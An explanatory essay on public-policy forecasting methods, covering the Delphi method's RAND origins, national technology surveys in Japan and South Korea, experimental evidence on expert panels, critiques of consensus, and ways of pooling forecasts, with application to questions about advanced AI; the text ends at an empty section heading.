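# Applying public-policy forecasting methods to long-range questions about advanced technology

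## Forecasting for public policy and what it was built to do

Policy forecasting is the practice of estimating what may happen, and how likely it is, so that a government or other public body can better decide what to do now. Since the 1950s, governments and research institutes have developed organised methods for this, most of which start by collecting the judgement of specialists. The hardest cases concern transformative technologies, which people expect to change the economy or society at least as much as electricity did. Advanced artificial intelligence is the best documented current example. Such technologies have few precedents, and their effects may be decades away. Researchers disagree about whether methods that work tolerably for nearer-term questions still give usable answers for these technologies.

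A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability attached, such as a 30 per cent chance that a given country will have nuclear weapons by 2040. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), the logician Olaf Helmer reserved the word "prediction" for statements about the future without a probability. A long-range forecast concerns something ten or more years ahead. Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform policy. The people who run a foresight exercise need not say which future will happen, so a ministry can finish one with a list of research priorities and no probabilities. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. The organisers decide beforehand whom to ask, how to word the questions, and how to combine the answers.

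Public-policy forecasting often uses three methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, usually for two or more rounds. In scenario planning, a group writes several coherent accounts of how the future could go, without claiming that any of them will happen, and checks its plans against each one. In expert consensus, the oldest and simplest of the three, specialists talk until they can all endorse one position.

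### From a bombing study to national surveys

Delphi began as military research. Daye (2018) traces the ideas behind it to 1948 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with strong ties to the US Air Force. The Air Force paid for a study called Project Delphi, in which RAND asked experts to take the part of a Soviet planner, choose the best industrial targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts took part, the report appeared in November 1951, and the estimates ran from 167 to about 360 bombs.

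*The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), an early handbook, explains why RAND asked people for their judgments even though it had mathematicians and computers. The alternative was long and costly data collection, followed by computer models almost too large for the machines of the early 1950s. Even then, the result would have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

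Delphi stayed inside RAND for more than a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the first open account of the method and described its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. A year later, Helmer and Theodore Gordon published a long-range study of six topics, from automation to war prevention, which introduced Delphi to people outside defence. They reported finding almost no tested methods for looking that far ahead. Linstone and Turoff estimated that researchers had run hundreds of Delphi studies by 1969 and perhaps thousands by 1974. They wrote that this growth seemed out of proportion to the small amount of controlled experiment behind it, and attributed it to demand from large, scattered groups that needed a way to confer and had no adequate alternative.

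Scenario planning has a similar history. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023), a report for the European Commission, describes its use first by military users, including RAND, then by large companies such as Shell, and then by governments.

Japan has the longest record of any government. Helmer prepared a talk on the year 2000 for a Tokyo conference in September 1967. Cuhls (2016) dates the start of Japan's national technology survey to 1969, with the first results published in 1971. The government has repeated the survey about every five years since. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the education and science ministry, has run it since the fifth round. NISTEP (2024) counts about 5,300 experts in the eleventh survey, carried out in 2019.

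NISTEP's invitation to respondents for the twelfth survey, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), describes about 836 topics in eight fields, with a horizon of 2055. NISTEP asked experts how important each topic is, how Japan compares with other countries, when the topic will be realized, and what Japan should tackle first to achieve it. It planned two rounds, with the second open only to people who had answered the first. Only the question about timing is a forecast, and experts answer it with a date rather than a probability. The other three are about setting priorities, which fits the survey's official purpose of supplying evidence for the national plan for science, technology and innovation.

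The ministry has also come to rely less on Delphi alone. MEXT's *2040年の未来予測* (2020), a chapter on the outlook for 2040, describes a fifty-year shift from questions about technology towards questions about social needs, and then towards scenarios that combine the two. In the eleventh survey, NISTEP used trend scanning, workshops on desirable futures, a Delphi survey on the technologies, and scenarios that brought the results together.

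In the Canon Institute for Global Studies' (2024) table of early government programmes, Japan is the only country listed from 1971 until 1991. The United States, New Zealand, Germany, South Korea, Britain and France then all started programmes within about three years. Germany and France used Delphi, and Britain used it alongside other methods. South Korea's sixth national exercise, which Dannemand Andersen and colleagues describe, closely resembles the Japanese model. Its organisers listed 241 future technologies with a horizon of 2045 and asked experts about each one's importance, timing and the policies it would need. They received 2,147 replies in the first round and 1,617 in the second, about a quarter fewer.

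### The founders' argument

The people who built these methods knew that opinion is weak evidence, and their reply to that objection starts in the philosophy of science. A common view in the 1950s held that explaining an event and predicting it are the same operation, in which one deduces the event from a general law and a description of the circumstances. The deduction is a prediction if made before the event and an explanation if made afterwards. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, call this the "covering laws" doctrine.

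In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1960), Helmer (listed in RAND's catalogue as Helmer-Hirschberg) and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepted the doctrine for the exact sciences and rejected it for the rest. Their "inexact sciences" include engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. In these fields, they argued, people can sometimes predict what they cannot explain. An experienced nurse, for example, may correctly predict that a patient will get worse overnight without being able to name any law from which this follows. If so, a field can have respectable tools for prediction before it has good theory. Helmer and Rescher proposed two such tools, the systematic use of expert judgement and "pseudoexperimentation", in which people experiment on a simulation, or in a game with human players, instead of on the world itself.

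Helmer (1967) argued in *Analysis of the Future* that where theory is missing, planners can either wait until social science is as dependable as physics or collect experts' intuitions and use them as systematically as possible. He added that mathematical models still depend on judgement. Even with a formal model of the national economy, a person has to choose the inputs, decide where the model applies and interpret the results. The planner can only choose whether to organise that judgement, which for Helmer meant choosing experts carefully, giving them good working conditions and combining their views cautiously. He distrusted ordinary round-table discussions, where the senior or loudest person prevails and people hate to back down from what they have said in public.

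Ten years later Helmer made the same case from the planner's side. Someone starting a newspaper can survey readers now, because tastes will not change much before the first issue. Someone planting trees must choose between lumber and wood pulp decades before the harvest, and will act on some belief about future demand for wooden houses and newsprint, whether or not anyone writes it down. A planner who refuses to forecast therefore still relies on a private forecast that nobody can inspect. Helmer held that even an imprecise forecast is worth having if it separates the uncertainty that more work could remove from the uncertainty that nobody can yet remove.

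He also wanted two kinds of forecast for any plan, one of the conditions the planner cannot control and one of what would follow from each policy under consideration. The second kind matters because human action changes most of the things that governments ask about. The date of a breakthrough in solar power, for example, depends partly on how much money goes into solar research, including the government's own funding.

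Helmer conceded that a list of expert probabilities does not explain causes. He addressed this with cross-impact analysis, in which experts take each pair of possible events and estimate how much the first, if it happened, would raise or lower the probability of the second. The estimates fill a square table, which he called "the next best thing to a theory". He and Paul Gray had used the approach in 1974 for long-range transport planning in California, which depended on vehicles, energy, land use, population and people's values, with no established theory connecting them.

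This argument proves less than it may seem to, though I would not call it naive. The best evidence available can still be worthless. If experts know nothing useful about a question, carefully collecting their views still produces an official figure, which a planner may trust more than a private hunch that deserves just as little trust. The argument also needs the premise that the experts' judgements on this particular question carry some information, and only a record of past forecasts can support that premise.

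Helmer offered one piece of such a record, a check of earlier Delphi forecasts which found that about 60 per cent of the events experts had given a 60 per cent chance of happening by the date of the check had happened. This is a claim about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. But the paper he cited appeared in 1970 and compared Delphi studies from 1964 and 1969, so the events had had at most about six years to occur, and the result is not evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. Helmer's own long-range forecasts had mixed accuracy. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, his talk for Tokyo, Helmer (1967) rated it "virtually certain" that by 2000 the world would have more than five billion people, which was right, and a permanent colony on the Moon, which was wrong. McKiernan (2007), in *Delphi Method*, a short encyclopedia entry, identifies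 the most likely weakness, which is that experts struggle with major structural change, partly because each of them sees only a piece of the problem.

### What makes a question easier to forecast

How much information experts have depends heavily on what one asks them. Four features of a question help.

- There are similar past cases. A forecaster can then pick a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the present one, and work out a base rate, which is how often the event happened in that set.
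- The definition is stable, so that people will agree at the end whether the thing has happened.
- Feedback arrives within a few years, while the people who made the forecast are still around and still remember why they made it.
- The experts have learned from that feedback. This does not follow automatically from the third feature, since results can come in every year without anyone comparing them with what the experts said.

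The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring experts' political forecasts, and his work supports all four. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues looked for questions on which a 25-year forecast had a fair chance of success. They chose changes in national borders and in which states have nuclear weapons, because scholars already know something about what leads up to these changes and because they are uncommon but not extremely rare (between 5 and 25 per cent over 25 years). A question passes their "clairvoyance test" if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what the words mean. They admit that some of their own questions failed, since people could dispute what counts as a formally declared nuclear power.

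They expect experts to beat outsiders only to the extent that experts can get the feedback that turns professional knowledge into accurate judgement. They add that credentials are also not enough because specialists have a career interest in the importance of their subject, so scholars of nuclear proliferation should be expected to predict a lot of proliferation.

A government might ask how many pupils a school district will have in five years. Most of those children have already been born, and many are already in the district's schools; that year's eleven-year-olds are six today. Past registers show what share of each year group usually stays on and how many families move in or out. Pupils will be counted the same way then as now, by who is on the register on a given autumn day. There is a new count every year, so a planner who guessed too high last time can adjust. A new housing estate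 or an influx of refugees can still make the forecast wrong, but the planner knows roughly how large such errors tend to be.

No economy has reached the point where machines do most paid work, so there is no direct base rate for forecasting when that will happen. The mechanisation of farming is an uncertain guide because the workers who left the land found other paid jobs, and people disagree about whether that would happen again. The question is also ambiguous. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, and "paid work" could mean only today's jobs or also jobs that do not exist yet, so two experts who name dates thirty years apart may have different events in mind. Someone who answers "2060" may not learn how good the answer was until then. AI researchers know a great deal about the machines, but hardly anyone has had the chance to make this sort of forecast repeatedly and be corrected.

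Only part of the gap comes from the difference in time, five years against several decades. The school question would be harder over fifteen years, because the youngest pupils are not yet born, but the past cases, the definition and the practised forecasters would all still be there. Many policy questions fall somewhere in between. Nuclear proliferation, for example, has past cases and a workable definition, but a forecaster may wait 25 years for the result.

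### Two positions on the long range

Tetlock and colleagues name two broad views of how far such forecasting can go. One, Radical Skepticism, holds that forecasting many years ahead soon becomes hopeless. Small errors and accidents compound over time, as in weather models, where a tiny mistake in the starting data ruins the forecast within weeks. Historical events also depend on earlier ones, so one unforeseeable event can change everything after it. A Radical Skeptic therefore expects expertise to make no difference to long-range accuracy, and attributes any apparent success to luck or an easy question.

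Moderate Meliorism is the view that predictability falls with time, but faster on some topics than others, so that on some questions informed people can forecast better than chance, and better than outsiders, even a decade or more ahead. Meliorists accept that shocks will sometimes defeat the best forecasters, and that expert communities are prone to fads, groupthink and self-promotion.

Skeptics and Meliorists agree that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. They disagree about how steep the decline is, whether it varies by subject, and whether knowledge of a subject slows it. These are empirical questions, but they take a long time to settle, and the choice of forecasting questions can decide the result in advance. Skeptics would easily win if the question were who will be president of the United States in 25 years, and Meliorists would easily win if it were whether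 Pakistan is more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear weapon. Tetlock had put suitable questions to forecasters in 1988 and 1997, but the last of the 25-year forecasts came due only in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed, and the forecasters were rushed. They also chose topics that change slowly and have known causes, so even a clear win for the Meliorists on those topics would not show that anyone can predict when an unprecedented technology will arrive.

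## The Delphi method: repeated rounds of anonymous expert estimates

Japan and South Korea use Delphi to estimate when future technologies will arrive, a kind of forecast experts rarely get to practise. The method is worth using for this only if asking experts several times gives a better answer than asking them once. Experimenters have tested whether it does since the 1960s, though mostly on questions much easier than the ones governments ask.

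### How a study runs

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four requirements for a Delphi. Panel members answer anonymously, they answer more than once, they learn about each other's answers only through a summary that the organiser controls, and the organiser combines their final answers by arithmetic. Only the organiser, whom most writers call the facilitator, knows who gave which answer.

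The facilitator first chooses the panel. Rowe and Wright recommend five to twenty people whose knowledge covers the whole problem, rather than a group from one speciality. Little evidence supports the recommended size. Brockhoff compared panels of five, seven, nine and eleven people and found no clear difference in accuracy, and Boje and Murnighan got the same result with panels of three, seven and eleven. National surveys, with thousands of respondents, are far larger than the recommended size.

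In the original Delphi method, the first questionnaire is open-ended. Panel members say which developments matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a list. Most later studies start from a list the facilitator wrote, which saves a round but limits the panel to questions the facilitator thought to ask. For a technology, panel members usually estimate the year by which there is an even chance that a specified thing will exist.

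Each member answers alone. The facilitator then sends everyone the median, or middle answer, and the two quartiles, which cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. In the classical version, members whose answers lie outside the quartiles must also give reasons, which the facilitator circulates without names. All the members then answer again and may keep their previous answers.

The facilitator stops when the answers no longer change much between rounds. The answers may still be far apart, and Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds just to force agreement when panelists have good reasons to differ. They suggest that three rounds of fixed questions are generally enough. Brockhoff found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while Erffmeyer and colleagues saw gains until the fourth. Panelists also drop out during extra rounds, as they did in South Korea's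 survey, and nobody knows whether those who leave are worse forecasters or just busier. The median of the last round becomes the panel's forecast.

Suppose seven panellists say when a technology will have an even chance of being in commercial use.

| Panellist | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2032 | 2035 |
| B | 2035 | 2037 |
| C | 2038 | 2039 |
| D | 2040 | 2040 |
| E | 2050 | 2045 |
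| F | 2070 | 2050 |
| G | never | never |

The median is D's answer, 2040. G's answer of "never" makes it impossible to calculate an average, but a median depends only on the order of the answers. The quartiles are the second and sixth answers, 2035 and 2070, which are 35 years apart. After seeing these figures, five of the seven experts move towards the middle. The median is still 2040, but the quartiles are now 2037 and 2050, which are 13 years apart.

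The panel now agrees much more than it did, without any new evidence. F lowered their estimate by twenty years after learning only that it was far from the others. If the facilitator now reports "2040, with the middle half of the panel between 2037 and 2050", readers will not see that one of the seven experts still thinks the technology will never arrive. The range shows how much the panellists' best guesses differ, but readers may also take it to mean that there is an even chance of the technology arriving between those two years. Seven people who are all very unsure could happen to name the same year, so a narrow range would not show that they were confident.

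### Gordon and Helmer's study of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which made Delphi famous, used a more elaborate version of the method to look ten to fifty years ahead on six topics: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of these worked at RAND, which ran the study, and seven more were RAND consultants, so just over half the respondents had ties to the organisation. Each topic had its own panel, which answered four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14 or 15 replies per round.

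Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel to list inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years, and condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each member divided 100 percentage points for each item among a series of periods, including "later than 2013" and "never". From this, they worked out the year by which that member gave the item a 50 per cent chance of being achieved. They judged that the panel already agreed well enough on ten items, told the members so, and invited objections. One of the ten was reliable weather forecasts, with a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988. Gordon and Helmer sent back 17 of the other 39 items, some of them reworded, and asked members with unusual views to give reasons.

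One of the 17 was about drugs that change personality. In the second round, the median date for their popular use was 2050. In the third round, Gordon and Helmer asked about "widespread and socially widely accepted" use of non-narcotic drugs, and the median fell to 2000. Before the fourth round, they gave the panel a minority's argument that it would take fifty years or more because research had barely begun and the public would resist. But the median fell further, to 1983, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000. The final report gives this fairly narrow forecast, though the median of much the same panel had moved 67 years in about four months. Gordon and Helmer guessed that the more precise wording had helped to narrow the range, but were less sure that it explained the shift in the median.

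Some estimates were steadier. For the chemical correction of hereditary defects, the median moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the interquartile range narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. Other final medians were 1986 for controlled fusion power, 1990 for limited control of regional weather and 1994 for general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases. The panel's median date for breeding intelligent animals, such as apes, to do low-grade labour was 2020.

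Across all the questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. The remaining gap was still about as long as the time to the median date. If the median date was *x* years away, the lower quartile was on average about two thirds of *x* away and the upper quartile about five thirds of *x*. For an event that the panel expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, that gives quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

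They acknowledged several faults in the exercise. Panel members came and went between rounds. Perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous, and some required a date for things that would happen gradually. Members also answered questions outside their own field.

One panellist objected that no honest forecast is possible, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *f(x)* be the probability of the event if the forecaster announces the probability *x*. The forecaster needs a value for which *f(x)* = *x*, because announcing that value leaves it true. Suppose the event is a shortage, and announcing a probability of zero would leave the real probability at 90 per cent. If every ten points added to the announcement prompts enough preparation to cut the real probability by five, the consistent announcement is 60 per cent, since 90 minus 30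 is 60. Such a value exists whenever *f* changes smoothly, so an honest forecast is possible even if publishing it changes the outcome. A ministry that acts on its own forecast would still have to know *f*, which is harder to work out than the original question.

### Whether the rounds improve accuracy

Nobody could check the 1964 forecasts at the time, so RAND turned to questions whose answers it could look up. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments from 1968 in which paid students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to guess. They wrote down a number, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again.

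Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, repeated the exercise with real forecasts. In May 1969 they asked 151 students about events one to six months away, including how many votes Georges Pompidou would receive in the French presidential election and how many minutes the first astronaut to leave the landing craft would spend on the Moon. They later found usable answers to 32 of the 40 questions. Four groups answered each question, giving 128 group medians to compare.

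| Group medians after feedback | Closer to the truth | Unchanged | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalkey, almanac questions | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Dalkey and Brown, forecasts | 45 | 69 | 14 |

When a group's median changed, it moved toward the correct answer about 64 per cent of the time on Dalkey's almanac questions and 76 per cent of the time on the forecasts. None of Dalkey's eleven groups had more changes for the worse than for the better.

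The size of the gain is much less impressive. Dalkey and Brown measured error as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the group's median and the correct figure, so 0 is a perfect answer and 0.69 means the group was wrong by a factor of two. In the groups that gave a single number for each forecast, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96. The typical group was therefore wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after it.

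The spread of answers shrank far more than the error did. Dalkey and Brown divided each group's error by the standard deviation of its answers, a measure of spread. This ratio rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8. Judging the panel's reliability by how closely its members agreed would therefore have been more misleading after the feedback than before. Dalkey had seen the same thing with almanac questions and concluded that the groups had converged too much. He had also asked some students for a range with their best guess, and pooling the ranges gave a spread about three times as wide as that of the best guesses alone.

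Dalkey tried to work out where the improvement came from. Convergence alone cannot make a median more accurate. In the seven-person example, the median could not change because nobody crossed it. Dalkey divided his students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers had been more accurate, so when the swingers moved towards the middle of the group, the group's average moved towards the holdouts and the truth. He also found that, of two people equally far from the median, the one further from the true answer tended to move more, as though some people had knowledge that they used only on the second try. This effect was much weaker than the pull of the median.

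This depends on the most stubborn people knowing more than the others. That seems to be true when the question is how many telephones there are in Africa, since a student who has some idea of the number has a reason to keep their estimate. On a question where confidence is unrelated to knowledge, the same process would move the group towards whoever is most stubborn.

Later experimenters disagree about what the feedback contributes. Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback. In one, as many medians got worse as got better, and in the other, more got worse, so he credited the feedback with the gain. But Boje and Murnighan, and Parenté and colleagues, found that people who reconsidered alone did as well as or better than people who saw the group's figures. The kind of feedback may partly explain the disagreement. Dalkey found no benefit from circulating reasons as well as statistics.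 In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw averages, but that their changes tended to be improvements. They therefore recommend circulating reasons from every member, because two people can give the same date for different reasons.

A count of studies makes Delphi look stronger than the studies' detailed results do. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, compared it with averaging the forecasts of people who never interact, and found 12 studies in favour of Delphi, two against and two ties. According to their 2001 chapter, five of the 12 showed statistically significant gains, and two of those five may rest on the same data. In the other seven, Delphi came out ahead more often than not, or by a margin that could be chance, or only under certain conditions. Parenté and colleagues,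 in the last group, found that panels got better over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would. For a technology that may never arrive, predicting whether it will matters at least as much as predicting when.

Delphi was more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with no clear difference in a few others. Brockhoff's Delphi panels did better than discussion groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Its closest rival is the nominal group technique, in which people estimate privately, discuss the estimates face to face and then estimate privately again. Two studies favoured that technique, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Delphi's remaining advantage over it is that participants don't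 have to travel.

Delphi usually seems to be slightly more accurate than a single round of averaging on questions where the panel already knows something relevant. Many participants in these experiments were students, and Dalkey and Brown's longest forecasts looked about six months ahead. None of the experiments tested whether the results extend to thirty-year forecasts.

### Who is on the panel

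If the gains come from panelists who know the subject, the choice of panel should matter, and some evidence suggests it does. Jolson and Rossow ran separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. When panelists do not know the subject, the feedback they receive is mostly other people's guesses.

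It is hard to identify the most knowledgeable panelists beforehand. RAND first tried asking them to rate their own competence. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, used these ratings to calculate the consensus, and Gordon and Helmer suggested doing the same in future studies. But in several experiments by Dalkey, the students who rated themselves highest were never more accurate than the whole group. Later results are mixed, and Rowe and Wright count more studies against self-ratings than for them. Larréché and Moinpour got better estimates by keeping only the people who did well on an outside measure of expertise, but not by keeping the most confident. This is one argument for weighting experts by tested performance.

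Dalkey averaged a whole group's self-ratings on each question and found that the higher the average, the smaller the group's error tended to be. Dalkey and Brown found a correlation of −0.60 between the two on their forecasts, compared with −0.46 on almanac questions. So while people are poor at judging whether they know more than others in their group, the group as a whole has some sense of which questions it can answer. A facilitator could publish the average self-rating beside each forecast, which would help readers more than the narrowness of the range does.

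The choice of panellists can also bias a Delphi. Facilitators tend to invite colleagues and people their colleagues recommend, and those who accept often have a stake in the subject. Nanus, Wooten and Borko, who ran a Delphi on the social effects of multinational computer systems, admitted that their 56 eminent panellists probably leaned towards promoting the importance of such systems. More rounds will not correct a bias that the whole panel shares, because the figures sent back to members already contain it.

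### Sackman's attack and the replies

The harshest criticism came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the US Air Force, Sackman (1974) looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He advised companies and governments to stop using it until someone had shown that it worked.

Sackman thought the consensus was not genuine. He compared it with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with one fixed point of light. The light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. When people in groups of two or three said aloud how far it seemed to move, their estimates soon settled on a shared figure. Sackman argued that Delphi does the same to experts. The facilitator sends them a median, they take it for the right answer, and after three or four rounds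 the facilitator reports agreement. Members who hold out know they may be putting everyone through another tedious round.

Sackman also doubted that the experts were adding anything. When he had his graduate students order the events from the 1964 automation and science panels, their orderings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the original panels'. He presented this as an informal exercise that proved nothing by itself, but he had other examples, including a study at Bell Canada. Bedford had given 25 housewives and 26 specialists the same long questionnaire about future communication services in the home, and found remarkably few differences between their answers.

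A one-line question about a complex future event lets each respondent imagine a different event. In Paul Baran's study of information services for the home, first answers about the average value of one kind of financial transaction ranged from one cent to a hundred dollars. Panellists may also take little care over their answers. Sackman timed himself as a panellist in another Bell Canada study and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds each. He added that anonymity leaves nobody accountable for the result, since the facilitator only reports what the experts said, the experts are nameless, and the client only followed the best advice available.

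Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested on misconception, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. Gordon and Helmer had made the most general reply ten years earlier, arguing that vague questions, doubtful experts and biased answers trouble committees and private advisers at least as much as they trouble Delphi. This was in keeping with Helmer's view that planners depend on judgement anyway. They answered the charge of forced agreement by arguing that the method protects dissenters in principle, because the others have to read a dissenter's reasons before the next round. They conceded that their own study had not asked for reasons persistently enough.

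The experiments count against part of Sackman's case. In Sherif's dark room there was no movement to detect, so his subjects' estimates could converge only on each other. Dalkey's students answered questions that had true answers, and slightly more often than not the group ended up nearer the truth. Later studies mostly point the same way, so Sackman's suspicion that Delphi is worthless even on ordinary factual questions looks too strong. His evidence about experts is also weaker than it seems. Housewives and specialists may give similar answers because the specialists know nothing extra or because both groups are right, and only a comparison with what later happened can show which.

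Some of his other points have held up better. He complained that the experiments favouring Delphi had compared it with weak alternatives. In the best known of them, by Campbell in 1966, the Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of 16 economic indicators and the comparison groups on two, but the comparison groups had no leader and had to work to a fixed timetable. Rowe and Wright similarly warned, almost thirty years after Sackman, that the groups in Delphi experiments are usually much simpler than real ones. Dalkey and Brown found that agreement grew far faster than accuracy, which supports him on consensus. His comparison with the dark room fits best on the questions where governments most want help. When a panel estimates the arrival date of a technology with no precedent, it may have very little knowledge for a second round to bring out, which leaves only the median to influence the answers.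 Evidence from completed forecasts was scarce in the 1970s and not encouraging. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that contributors to a 1969 Delphi, looking back, found their own forecasts too optimistic.

### Delphi studies of artificial intelligence

Delphi was applied to artificial intelligence as early as 1964, when the automation panel estimated dates for automatic translation, robots that would do household chores, and the widespread use of automatic decision-making in management, which it expected by 1979. Gordon and Helmer first asked this panel a loosely worded question about machine intelligence, and the answers were so scattered that the upper quartile was "never". They replaced it with a question about a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they specified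 that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, and the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how better wording helps a panel to agree. The wording did help, but it did so by narrowing the question. A machine that passes a written test might or might not be able to run a factory or do research, so the narrower range of estimates did not help people who wanted to know about machine intelligence in general. Designers of Delphi studies on AI still have to choose between precise and broad questions. A precise test makes it easy to estimate a date and check the forecast, but it may leave out what the government cares about.

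The same panel also considered unemployment caused by automation. Nearly all its members thought the problem very serious. A third expected social upheaval, and most of the others thought suitable measures would prevent the worst. The members proposed ten such measures and rated each for how well it would work, how desirable it was and how likely governments were to adopt it. The three sets of ratings were highly correlated. On all three, creating new kinds of jobs and retraining workers were near the top, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation were at the bottom. Good policies may be more likely to pass, but Sackman's explanation for such patterns was that people forecast what they want. Facilitators should expect the same problem with AI, where many of the available experts build the technology or campaign about it.

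In 2025, Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI, and Calleo and Pilla published work on running Delphi with language models. An older experiment suggests a limit to using language models as panellists. Janet Sniezek gave all the members of her panels the same information, and they did no better than a plain average of separate answers. Rowe and Wright comment that there was no basis for improvement because the members had nothing to learn from one another. Several copies of one model are in nearly the same position. They may forecast different dates because their output varies at random, and feedback may bring the dates together, but no copy was trained on anything that the others were not. Models from different developers would differ more, though they too are trained on much of the same public text.

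With human panels, the problem is more likely to be slowness. Gordon and Helmer left two months between rounds and thought it too long, partly because the world changed in the meantime. Their war panel estimated the chance of a major war in June 1963 and again in January 1964, and none of the members who answered both times raised their ten-year figure. Gordon and Helmer attributed the drop to events in those seven months. In a field where a new system can change expert opinion within weeks, a facilitator cannot tell whether answers changed between rounds because panelists learned from each other or from the news, unless a second panel answers again at the same time without seeing any feedback.

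## Combining expert opinions by averaging, weighting or consensus

A Delphi study usually reports the median of the last round's answers. The organiser could instead average the answers, give more weight to the experts who did best on test questions, or ask the panel to negotiate a statement that every member accepts. The result can depend on the method chosen as much as on who is on the panel.

### Averaging

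Suppose five experts estimate the probability that a certain technology will be in use by 2040 at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The organiser could report the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20 per cent becomes 0.25 and 90 per cent becomes 9. To find their geometric mean, the organiser multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root (0.168 here), then converts the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself.

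| Rule | Pooled probability | If the lowest answer were 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 25% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14% | 6% |

The person who said 90 per cent contributes 18 of the mean's 25 percentage points. The median would be the same if that person had said 21 per cent. The geometric mean is very sensitive to answers close to 0 or 100. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, but changing one answer from the first to the second would cut the geometric mean by more than half, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

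The geometric mean handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery makes every expert double their odds, the pooled odds double too, so the organiser gets the same result by pooling before or after the discovery. With the mean, the two results can differ. Doubling the odds on the pooled 25 per cent gives 40 per cent, but averaging the five experts' new opinions gives 32. The mean is more convenient when a question has several possible answers, because if each expert's probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so do the means, while the medians may not. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports medians for most of its questions to AI specialists but uses means for this reason when the specialists divide 100 per cent among scenarios.

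None of these rules accounts for where the experts got their information. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two experts each hold a separate piece of evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds and reach 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, but all three rules give 80. Some forecasters therefore "extremise" a pooled forecast by raising its odds to a power above one. This is a mistake if the experts relied on the same evidence, such as a single article. Specialists in AI share much of their evidence, so a strong correction to their forecasts would be hard to justify.

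Pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than one person's forecast. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who had the best records in earlier forecasting contests. Thirty-eight of its questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. But individuals were less accurate than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median showed only weak signs of beating the first rule and did not beat the second. Averaging cancels errors in different directions but not errors that everyone shares.

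### Weighting experts by tested performance

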